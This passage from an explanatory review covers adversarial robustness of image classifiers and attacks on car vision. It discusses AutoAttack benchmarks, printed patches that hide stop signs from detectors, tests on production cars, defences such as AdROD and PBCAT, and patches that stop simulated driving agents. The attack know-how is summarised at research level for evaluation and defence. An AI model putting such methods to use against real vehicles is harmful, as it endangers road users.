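A weak test can also exaggerate a real improvement. Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module to a network and trained it adversarially. Under 20 steps of PGD, the module raised robust accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66%, a gain of 9.5 points. Under a stronger set of attacks, the gain was only 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. CIFS, an older module they tested, raised robust accuracy by two points under PGD but slightly lowered it under the stronger attacks.

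The stronger set of attacks was AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning, so designers can't weaken the test of their own defence by tuning it badly. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model classify it differently. The fourth changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed against a defence that only obstructs them. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

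The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes designs that tend to defeat standard attacks without becoming more robust, including models that have zero gradients, make random choices when classifying, or run an optimisation for each image. These rules have made results comparable, but AutoAttack is still a fixed test, so a defence can do better against it than against an attack designed for that defence.

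### How far more data and computation can go

Robust accuracy on this benchmark rose steadily for several years. One of the top three models in March 2021 scored 64.6%, and the best model of 2023 reached 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether a lack of scale explained the remaining gap.

They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has too few photographs for this purpose, so image generators of varying quality supplied between 5 million and 100 million synthetic ones. The researchers then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, their main formula would reduce to

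$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. The researchers' largest network then set a record of 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, drawn partly from 300 million different synthetic images.

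The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, around a billion times the computation behind the record network. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The estimate is a very long extrapolation, because the largest runs used to fit the formulas took only about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. It also assumes the training methods and network type of 2024. It is good evidence that solving the problem by enlarging those networks would take an impractical amount of computation, but much weaker evidence about what a better method could do.

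### Attacked images that people misread

The researchers then checked whether a perfect score was possible. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

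People can misclassify an image that is still readable, so the researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

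This makes the benchmark somewhat unfair to robust models, but it doesn't explain most of their failures. Of the images the network got wrong, the other 1,902 (72%) were still valid. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for people. The human figures are rough because they come from three of the researchers, and the attack targeted the network rather than people.

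### The record since 2024

In June 2024, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% with *MeanSparse*, a modification of Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network. They averaged each of the network's internal signals over the training images, then replaced any signal close to its average with the average itself. They reasoned that small variations around the average reveal little about the object but give an attacker something to manipulate. The replaced signals also pass on no gradient, and missing gradients have made other defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack's gradient-free part offers some protection against that mistake, but an attack designed for MeanSparse would be a better test of the extra 1.6 points.

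*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that this model still led RobustBench and that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The lack of new entries suggests that the record has stood partly because fewer researchers are trying to beat it, and not only because the problem is hard.

The closest recent result comes from Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026). *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* describes their method, which adds random noise to every pixel and then repeatedly smooths the image with a filter that preserves edges, before the network classifies it. The attacker cannot predict the noise, so an attack that needs a very precise change will probably fail. The filter also removes some of what the attacker added. Combined with adversarial training, the method's best network reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, using about 35% of the training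 computation of the earlier record holder.

Defences that use random noise need special scrutiny, because an attack that works against one draw of the noise may fail against the next. An attacker can counter this by averaging gradients over many draws. For a small network without adversarial training, robust accuracy was 47.3% under an ordinary gradient attack and 30.8% under the averaged one. For the best network, it fell only from 74.32% to 73.00%.

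Stalder and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that computes its changes on images that have gone through the filter without the noise. They ran it only on two smaller adversarially trained networks, where the preparation step still improved robustness. However, its unusually large advantage against stronger changes disappeared, and they suspect that obstructed gradients had produced that part of the gain. Only the defence's designers have tested it with adaptive attacks, so given how earlier defences fared, its 73% should count as provisional until outsiders have tried to break it.

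| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues | 94.78% | 0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Stalder and colleagues, 2026 | 90.12% | 74.32% (73.00% with averaging) |

An attacker can still find a change that fools the record-holding model for about one image in four. But unlike in Go, most of the robustness from adversarial training remains when AutoAttack searches for new changes against each finished model. This is probably because the attacker's options are narrow enough for ten steps of PGD to find useful training examples.

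### What robustness costs in ordinary use

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images but not what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, robust models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from network design, since many robust models use older types of network. Robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar type.

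The loss of accuracy was larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, accuracy averaged 17.5 points lower than that of similar networks. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it averaged 8.5 points lower, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by only 4/255. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet is 62.12%.

A few points of accuracy can mean many more errors. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 misreads 0.5% of unaltered images and the record holder for robustness misreads 6.4%, almost 13 times as many. Suppose an operator must choose between them, and the ordinary model fails on every attacked image. If attackers alter a share *p* of all images, the two models make equally many errors when

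$$0.5\,(1-p) + 100\,p = 6.4\,(1-p) + 24.7\,p$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.07. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images it receives. Few cameras face attacks that often. However, this comparison counts all errors equally, and an attacker would choose the images on which an error does the most damage. A filter for banned images, which people try to evade all day, has a much better case for a robust model than a camera that sorts fruit.

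The loss may be partly avoidable. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under the 8/255 limit, MixedNUTS came closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The average accuracy of robust models in ordinary use has also risen, from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. Some concluded in a 2019 theoretical analysis that it is, while others have since argued that a better definition of robustness would reconcile it with accuracy.

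### Too many images that count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason why the problem has lasted so long. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. These include an enormous number that look like random noise, whereas the images that a person would clearly see as cats are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible images.

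To explore this set, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw a cat. They repeated this to collect many such images, then measured in how many independent directions the images varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ<sub>j</sub> is the amount of variation along one direction. If the images vary equally along *k* directions and not at all along the others, *d* equals *k*.

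A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a set of these images can vary in at most 3,072 independent directions. Real photographs of one class effectively varied in about 10, while the images that a standard network accepted as one class varied in about 3,060. Any other image is likely to be close to a set that extends in nearly every direction, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can be enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

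The effect persisted in CLIP, a more capable model trained on a large collection of captioned images. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the set of images that CLIP accepted as a match had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528. The set for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension.

If the explanation is right, the set of images that a network assigns to a class should have a lower dimension in more robust networks, and this held across 18 networks. The dimension was about 250 for the most robust, still far above that of real photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the images grown from noise began to look like recognisable dogs, horses and deer. In a simplified mathematical model, the distance from a random point to such a set also shrinks as the set's dimension rises.

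This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish which is the cause. Adversarial training pushes the network's class boundaries away from the training images, which could reduce the dimension as a side effect. The measurement itself also depends on fragility, because the search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the resulting images remain almost as varied as the noise they came from, so a high dimension may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. A more decisive test would be to train networks directly to accept lower-dimensional sets and see whether they resist attacks better.

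### What a limit of 8/255 says about physical danger

A limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. Researchers chose limits of this kind because the changes are usually hard to notice and easy to describe mathematically. Real attackers need not obey them. The limit is too loose in some cases, as the 727 unreadable images show, and far too strict in others because it excludes changes that would never confuse a person.

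Robustness against one kind of change often fails to carry over to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested networks against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. One network had been trained to resist changes of limited total size, rather than changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. When the attacker could alter 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, this network's accuracy fell to about 6%, compared with about 32% for a network trained specifically against changes to a few pixels.

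Visible changes can also fool models, even when they aren't designed for a particular model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against alterations such as semi-transparent geometric patterns, shifted colours, blur and artistic styles. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data, but models trained on more data are usually larger too. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size accounted for 12.5.

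So greater capability seems to improve robustness to alterations of this kind more than robustness to optimised attacks, under which a standard network can score zero. People still did better than the models. Under the heaviest geometric pattern, human accuracy stayed above 93%, while the best models misread about 13% of the images that people read correctly.

The benchmark also lets an attacker with full knowledge of the model change every pixel of the digital image after the camera has taken it. In a physical attack, someone who wants to fool a car's camera normally has to change an object in the scene, and the change must work at different distances, angles and light levels. But a sticker can alter its part of the image by far more than the benchmark's limit of 8/255.

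This weakens Carlini and colleagues' defence of small-change tests. They argued that a system that fails these tests will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The attacker with the sticker has a different kind of freedom rather than more of it, because he cannot adjust every pixel at will. A network with zero robust accuracy might therefore be hard to fool from the roadside, and one with 75% might be fooled by the first well-designed sticker.

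Nor is robust accuracy a failure rate, because it assumes an attacker who can alter every image, separately and without hurry.

Developers can also train against visible changes, but they have to guess which ones will matter. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images covered with geometric patterns. The training also protected it against patterns of other shapes, sizes and orientations, but changing the patterns' colours largely removed that protection.

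## Traffic-sign and object recognition in cars

A printed patch on a stop sign is the standard example of an attack on a car's vision system. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there.

Cars read signs with a camera and an object detector. A classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, whereas a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. It then discards boxes with low scores. To hide a stop sign, an adversarial patch must lower the score of every box that would otherwise mark the sign.

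### From the laboratory to the road

An adversarial patch on a street sign has to keep working as the car approaches, whereas an attack on a digital image has to work only once, on pixels the attacker knows exactly. During the approach, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the image and the viewing angle changes. Sunlight, the printer and the camera also alter the colours. Attackers allow for this by optimising the patch over many simulated views, but a pattern that works fairly well across these views is harder to find than one that works perfectly on a single image.

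Even an effective adversarial patch works over only part of a car's approach to a sign. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, attached a patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector beyond 12 metres, because the camera could not capture the pattern well enough. It defeated the detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than that.

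In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier mistake it for another sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier did not have to find the sign in the scene first, as a detector does. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the same signs did not fool two standard detectors. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested three other attack methods on printed stop signs. Most of the altered signs failed as attacks when photographed, especially from further away, and the study concluded that autonomous vehicles might have little to fear in many real circumstances.

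That conclusion was reasonable for the attacks of 2017, but researchers soon designed adversarial patches to fool detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

The best evidence on production cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models, while other recent tests had each covered only one. All four were from 2023 or 2024 and from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers list the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not reveal which four of these five they tested, to protect the manufacturers.

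One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, giving five combinations of car and sign. The researchers recreated three published hiding attacks. Because the cars' software is secret, they optimised each attack against two publicly available detectors, hoping it would transfer to the cars. This produced six patches for each sign and, across the five combinations, 30 tests. In each test they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

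All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same three attack methods had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against research models they were not designed for. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably does not explain the gap, because on the detectors used in the original papers, the recreated attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals.

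The low average understates the risk for one of the cars. Both successful attacks were on stop signs in the car that recognised both kinds of sign, so two of the six stop-sign patches defeated it every time. An attacker could find out which ones by renting that model for an afternoon. One of the two patches came from a method that had transferred to other research models only 18.9% of the time, so this car was easier to fool than those models.

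The test conditions also favoured the cars, because a slow car gets many more chances to detect a sign. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before the sign, compared with under four seconds at 30 miles per hour. Each patch was also tested only three times, and a patch that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Chance can't plausibly account for all 28 failures, but any single failure is weak evidence that a patch doesn't work.

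The three attacks date from 2018 to 2022, and newer patches may transfer better. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised patches against several detectors at once and found that they fooled detectors they had not been optimised against more often than earlier patches did.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the cars' resistance may come from how they use detections. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's position. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that position, even when it had been visible for only one second and hidden for a minute.

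The car's memory of detected signs is probably meant for ordinary driving rather than security. A new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, so the car has to store the sign until then. This memory also makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because a single detection anywhere along the approach is enough for the car to store the sign.

Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect and memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success over the whole approach are

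$$P_{\text{hiding}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five frames, a hiding attack that must work in all five succeeds 3% of the time, while an appearing attack that needs only one succeeds 97% of the time. A test that averages over frames would score both attacks at 50%.

The researchers applied a version of this calculation to real measurements, using a different success rate for each stretch of road. With full knowledge of the detector, one attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. Its estimated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. The other two attacks fell from 87.1% per frame to 45.1% against a car with memory, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. An appearing attack from the same paper as the strongest hiding attack had about a third of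 that attack's per-frame success rate, yet its estimated success against a car with memory was 87.6%.

These estimates assume that a patch's success at one distance is independent of its success at the next. If a patch that works at 15 metres usually also works at 10, hiding attacks will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Memory also cannot fully explain the road results, because the car without memory resisted all six of its patches and the only car that failed had memory. The cars' unknown detectors must account for part of the difference.

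Memory still gives useful protection without adversarial training, but only against one kind of attack. It helps the other kind, appearing attacks, which the road tests did not include.

### Training detectors on patches

Adversarial training uses the same min-max formula for a detector as for a classifier, but the attacker may change a small area of each object by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. During training, developers paste patches onto objects in the images, and the detector learns to find the objects anyway.

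A detector trained on adversarial patches may learn to cope only with patches like those it has seen. Developers can't train it on every shape, size, texture and position, and each patch takes computation to optimise. Most experiments on this problem have used patches meant to hide people rather than stop signs, so they provide only indirect evidence about signs.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors in several ways and attacked each with a printed-style patch and two kinds of patterned clothing. They optimised the attacks against the finished, defended detectors. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

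| Training | No attack | Patch | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | not reported | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Slight changes to every pixel | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT (both, with patches placed where they do most damage) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help against the clothing, or even against the test patch. Training on slight changes to every pixel helped more, although no one can make such changes on a street. The researchers suggest this is because the changes cover the whole image and so prepare the detector for attacks in any position. Combining the two methods worked best and reduced ordinary performance by less than one point. But the benefit depended on the type of detector. On one recent design, average precision under the textured-clothing attack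 was only 16.8.

More rounds of training give mixed results, as they did with the Go programs. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a detector on patches and then optimised new patches against it. More training rounds made the detector more robust on average, but new patches still lowered its performance. When the researchers trained on three new patches per round and dropped the old ones, the detector became worse at handling the previous round's patches, but keeping the old patches in the training set solved this. Optimising one new patch took about three and a half hours on a consumer graphics card, so an attacker could easily run another round.

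Many other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to find and remove the patch first. They can overfit too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94 kinds of patch. With a defence called SAC, the detector's average precision was 4 against a clothing pattern unlike those in SAC's training data. Retraining SAC on a much wider range of patches, still without that pattern, raised the figure to 71. Another defence improved only from 18 to 22. Attacks designed around the defences defeated many of them, although defences that used randomness or large, complex models held up relatively well.

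### A different detector for every frame

Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, trains only on unattacked images to avoid overfitting to known patches. An attacker normally optimises a patch against one fixed detector. AdROD generates up to ten new detectors for each video frame, so the attacker can't know which ones will process the patch.

To generate them, a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, turns random numbers into small changes to a standard detector. If a layer of the standard detector has the weight matrix Θ, the new weights are

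$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. A layer with 256 rows and 256 columns has 65,536 weights, but at the width of four that AdROD uses, *B* and *A* together contain only 2,048 numbers. Across the whole detector, this reduces the hypernetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

One patch could still fool most of the detectors produced by changing the weights alone, so AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each four-by-four block of the image. The random numbers that produce a detector also set the order of its shuffle, and training teaches each detector to handle its own shuffle. In tests on stop signs, one attack succeeded 72.8% of the time against the standard detector, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone, and 19.5% with both.

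Ten detectors also produce more false detections than one, so AdROD keeps doubtful detections only where the detectors disagree most. A patch rarely fools all ten, so they tend to disagree about an attacked object, but they tend to agree about harmless background that looks like an object. AdROD then combines the detections it keeps with the standard detector's output. On ordinary images, its average precision across all object types was 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the standard detector and 53.9 for one trained on attacked stop signs.

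Wu and colleagues tested AdROD on four kinds of object. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the patches for each object. The patches were added digitally and optimised against the undefended detector.

| Object | No defence | SAC (patch removal) | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 66% | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| Person | 64% | 38% | 66% | 13% |
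| Traffic light | 59% | 9% | 36% | 15% |
| Car | 89% | 59% | 56% | 27% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD on the object it had trained for and much worse on the others, with no benefit when the object to be detected was a person. With four other defences that do not use adversarial training, between 52% and 65% of attacks on stop signs still succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours AdROD, because a manufacturer would not train on stop signs alone and the tests did not include PBCAT or any other detector trained on attacks against many kinds of object.

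In the outdoor test, the printed patch defeated AdROD in 2.5% of frames, and adversarial training on stop signs did about as well. In a harder test, part of a vehicle-security challenge, a third party recorded a car approaching at 20 km/h. Two versions of the patch defeated the standard detector in 72% and 76% of frames, and AdROD in 22% and 31%.

### Adaptive attacks and running cost

AdROD was also tested against attackers who knew everything about the system except the random numbers it would draw. The attackers generated their own sample detectors and optimised a stop-sign patch against them. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed against the standard detector. Patches that were also optimised to reduce disagreement between the detectors were less successful.

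The results suggest that a better attack on AdROD may exist. Patches optimised against two sample detectors succeeded 25.7% of the time, but those optimised against ten succeeded only 15.3%. An attacker with ten detectors could ignore eight of them, so he should be able to do at least as well. The ten-detector patches also hid the sign from the standard detector only 22% of the time. Perhaps no patch can fool so many detectors at once, or perhaps the search was too weak to find one. As with other randomised defences, outsiders need to attack AdROD before the attacks' low success rates can be considered established.

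Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. On an embedded computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, this limits AdROD to 5.4 frames per second, or about 185 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for driving. Their second version normally runs only the standard detector and a tracker, and starts the extra detectors when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It adds about 3% to the running time when there is no attack, and handles 13.9 frames per second during one. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often against this version, in 5.8% of frames outdoors and about 34% in the third-party test. Adversarial training adds nothing to the running time.

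The faster version must detect an object at least once before it can detect that the object has disappeared. In a car with memory, that earlier detection may already have defeated the attack. In the outdoor test, the standard detector detected the sign between 20 and 12 metres away. A car travelling at 20 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, and three of the production cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. For such cars, the faster version would mainly help at higher speeds or when early detections are too brief to store. The slower version can also find a sign that the standard detector missed entirely, but it runs too slowly to meet the time limit on this hardware.

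Neither version addresses appearing attacks, the type that memory makes easier. To stop them, the car would have to check whether a detected sign is real, for instance by testing whether it makes sense in that place.

### Do vision-language models resist by themselves?

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that more capable models could make such defences unnecessary. Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. The researchers trained six VLMs further on driving tasks, including recognising German traffic signs, without using attacked images. They then altered the signs with shadows, using a published attack that chooses a shadow's shape and darkness to cause an error.

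The shadows reduced the accuracy of two smaller conventional classifiers from 95% to 56% and from 96% to 23%. The six VLMs, each trained separately for sign recognition, lost 8.6 to 15.8 percentage points. The VLM that was most accurate on unaltered signs fell from 99% to 86%. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of under 8% for VLMs, but that figure also covers steering and vehicle detection, and the average loss on signs alone was 12.7 points.

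Adversarial training helped the conventional classifiers much less than switching to a VLM did. It raised their accuracy on shadowed signs to 69% and 60%, but reduced their accuracy on ordinary signs to 74% and 68%. This drop is far larger than in the PBCAT or AdROD experiments, so it may be due more to how the researchers trained these classifiers than to adversarial training in general.

Although the attacks were new to the VLMs, all three came from earlier work on conventional vision systems, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not describe optimising any of them against the VLMs. The results therefore show how well VLMs resist attacks developed for other systems, but not how well they resist adaptive attacks. The transformer-based Go program also looked robust on this kind of test until researchers trained the adversary against it directly.

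One reason to expect something similar here is that several of the six models, including LLaVA-7B, process images with a version of CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues found that this kind of model would accept a vast range of meaningless images as a match for a description. Further training on driving could have changed this, but someone would have to attack the finished models directly to find out.

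The result does support a narrower claim about capability, that VLMs may be less vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. This would be valuable in production cars, where the most realistic threat is an attacker who can't examine the car's software and has to rely on such attacks. The result is also consistent with Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that larger image models better resist visible changes not designed for them. But the VLMs differed from the conventional classifiers in size, design and training data, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

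Speed is another obstacle to using VLMs in cars. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor. NVILA-8B, the most accurate model on unaltered signs, met the 100-millisecond limit, taking 80 milliseconds on the same kind of processor, but the computers in cars are much less powerful.

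## Complete driving systems under attack

A sign detector or a vision-language model is only one part of a self-driving car, so fooling it is dangerous only if the error changes how the car moves. For example, a car that has already stored a stop sign in memory may still stop correctly when its detector no longer detects the sign.

Most driving systems work as a chain. Cameras supply images, and many cars also use satellite positioning (GPS) and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Perception models turn the sensor data into a description of the lanes, vehicles and people nearby. A planner chooses waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few moments. A controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking commands, and fixed rules may override the result. End-to-end systems replace most of the chain with one network that turns images directly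 into waypoints or commands.

### Errors that never reach the wheels

Researchers have tested many attacks on driving models only on recorded journeys. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) looked for a single faint pattern that would mislead an end-to-end model when added to every frame of a driving video. Across 14 urban videos, the average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one model, 25.6 for another and 3.5 for a third. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

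These are open-loop tests, in which the model's decisions don't affect the next frame because the frames are recorded. In a moving car, a steering error changes the view, and the model may then correct the error or make it worse. Only a closed-loop test, in which the model drives, can show which happens.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three models on an Audi Q8 as it drove through intersections. The models predicted the car's path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Without an attack, all three had average errors below 8 centimetres. When PGD altered the 97 numbers slightly, the predicted end point moved by up to about 8 metres, and the simplest network usually did worst. The models therefore differed in robustness despite their nearly equal accuracy without an attack.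 Although the test used a real car, the predictions never reached its controls. The attack also assumes an intruder who can already change data inside the car's software, and who might find it easier to alter the steering command itself.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop tests run at Carnegie Mellon University in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The researchers took three open-source agents, the programs that control the simulated car, from CARLA's public competition and left their code and weights unchanged. All three drive from camera images without lidar. NEAT predicts waypoints, Rails predicts control commands, and TCP predicts both.

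The attacker knew the weights of the agent's image model but nothing about its controller or override rules. He could place one printed patch on a road, sign or building, but could not change it afterwards or interfere with GPS. The patch could be conspicuous because the researchers assumed no human driver was watching.

To design each patch, the researchers drove the agent through the chosen place several times and recorded its camera images. They then projected a candidate patch into every image at the correct size and angle, and adjusted the patch to reduce a loss that expressed the attacker's aim. For a stopping attack on a model that predicts waypoints, the loss was

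$$A = \sum_i \lVert (x_i, y_i)\rVert^2$$

where each (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) is a waypoint and the car is at (0, 0). The loss is zero when every waypoint lies at the car's current position, which means the car plans to go nowhere. For a model that predicts commands, the attack maximised braking. The steering attack used a different loss, which measured how far the planned speed and direction were from the ones the attacker wanted.

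The stopping patch, placed on a straight road, stopped all three agents, and none of them finished its route. The researchers repeated the test three times with TCP and got the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did one optimised without allowing for changes in colour, lighting and resolution.

In the steering attack, the researchers tried to send the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it miss a right turn elsewhere. The patches changed the direction of the planned waypoints, but the cars stayed on course.

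| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch with the override rule disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP (2022) | Car stopped | No effect on course | Car left its lane |
| NEAT (2021) | Car stopped | No effect on course | No effect on course |
| Rails (2021) | Car stopped | Not reported | Not reported |

TCP and NEAT both have a rule that compares the planned direction with the next GPS target on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the target and ignores the waypoints. TCP withstood the attack because of this rule, and left its lane once the researchers disabled the rule. They calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

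NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of its controller. Both agents use a PID controller, a standard device in engineering, which in its basic form sets the steering to

$$u_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is the difference between the car's direction and the planned one at time *t*. The three terms respond to the current error, the accumulated past errors and the latest change in the error, and the constants *K* set their weights. A weak or brief false direction may barely move the wheel, depending on those weights, but a strong and lasting one can still turn it. When the researchers disabled the rule and replaced the planned direction with a constant left turn, the car left its lane.

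### Why stopping is easier than steering

The stopping attack probably transferred between agents because every car must be able to stop anywhere. A GPS target indicates the route but not the obstacles on it, so a false stop does not conflict with the route. A rule that cancelled false braking would need independent evidence that the road was clear. If that evidence were wrong, the car would hit the obstacle it had braked for.

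Steering a car out of its lane is also harder for an attacker than stopping it. The car stops if its waypoints move closer to it, but it leaves the lane only if an error in a particular direction lasts long enough for the car to cross the line.

The steering results may still overstate how well the rules work, because the attacker did not know about the rules and so the attack was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about them might aim for an error small enough for the rules to allow. Suppose a rule allows an error of five degrees and the next GPS target is far ahead. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so at five degrees it would cross the line after about ten metres unless something else corrected it. The missing results for Rails matter too, because Rails is the only one of the three agents that doesn't use GPS targets.

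Override rules can also cause driving errors when there is no attack, as GPS-based rules did in earlier research that Wong and colleagues cite. Outside a simulator, ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so a real car would need a more precise way to locate itself before relying on such a rule.

The study tested stopping at one location and steering at two, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attacks easier. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and as far as the researchers know, no deployed vehicle has used them. The experiments are good evidence that controllers and rules can block an error, but they give little indication of how often an attack on a commercial car would succeed.

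### Moving an obstacle with stripes

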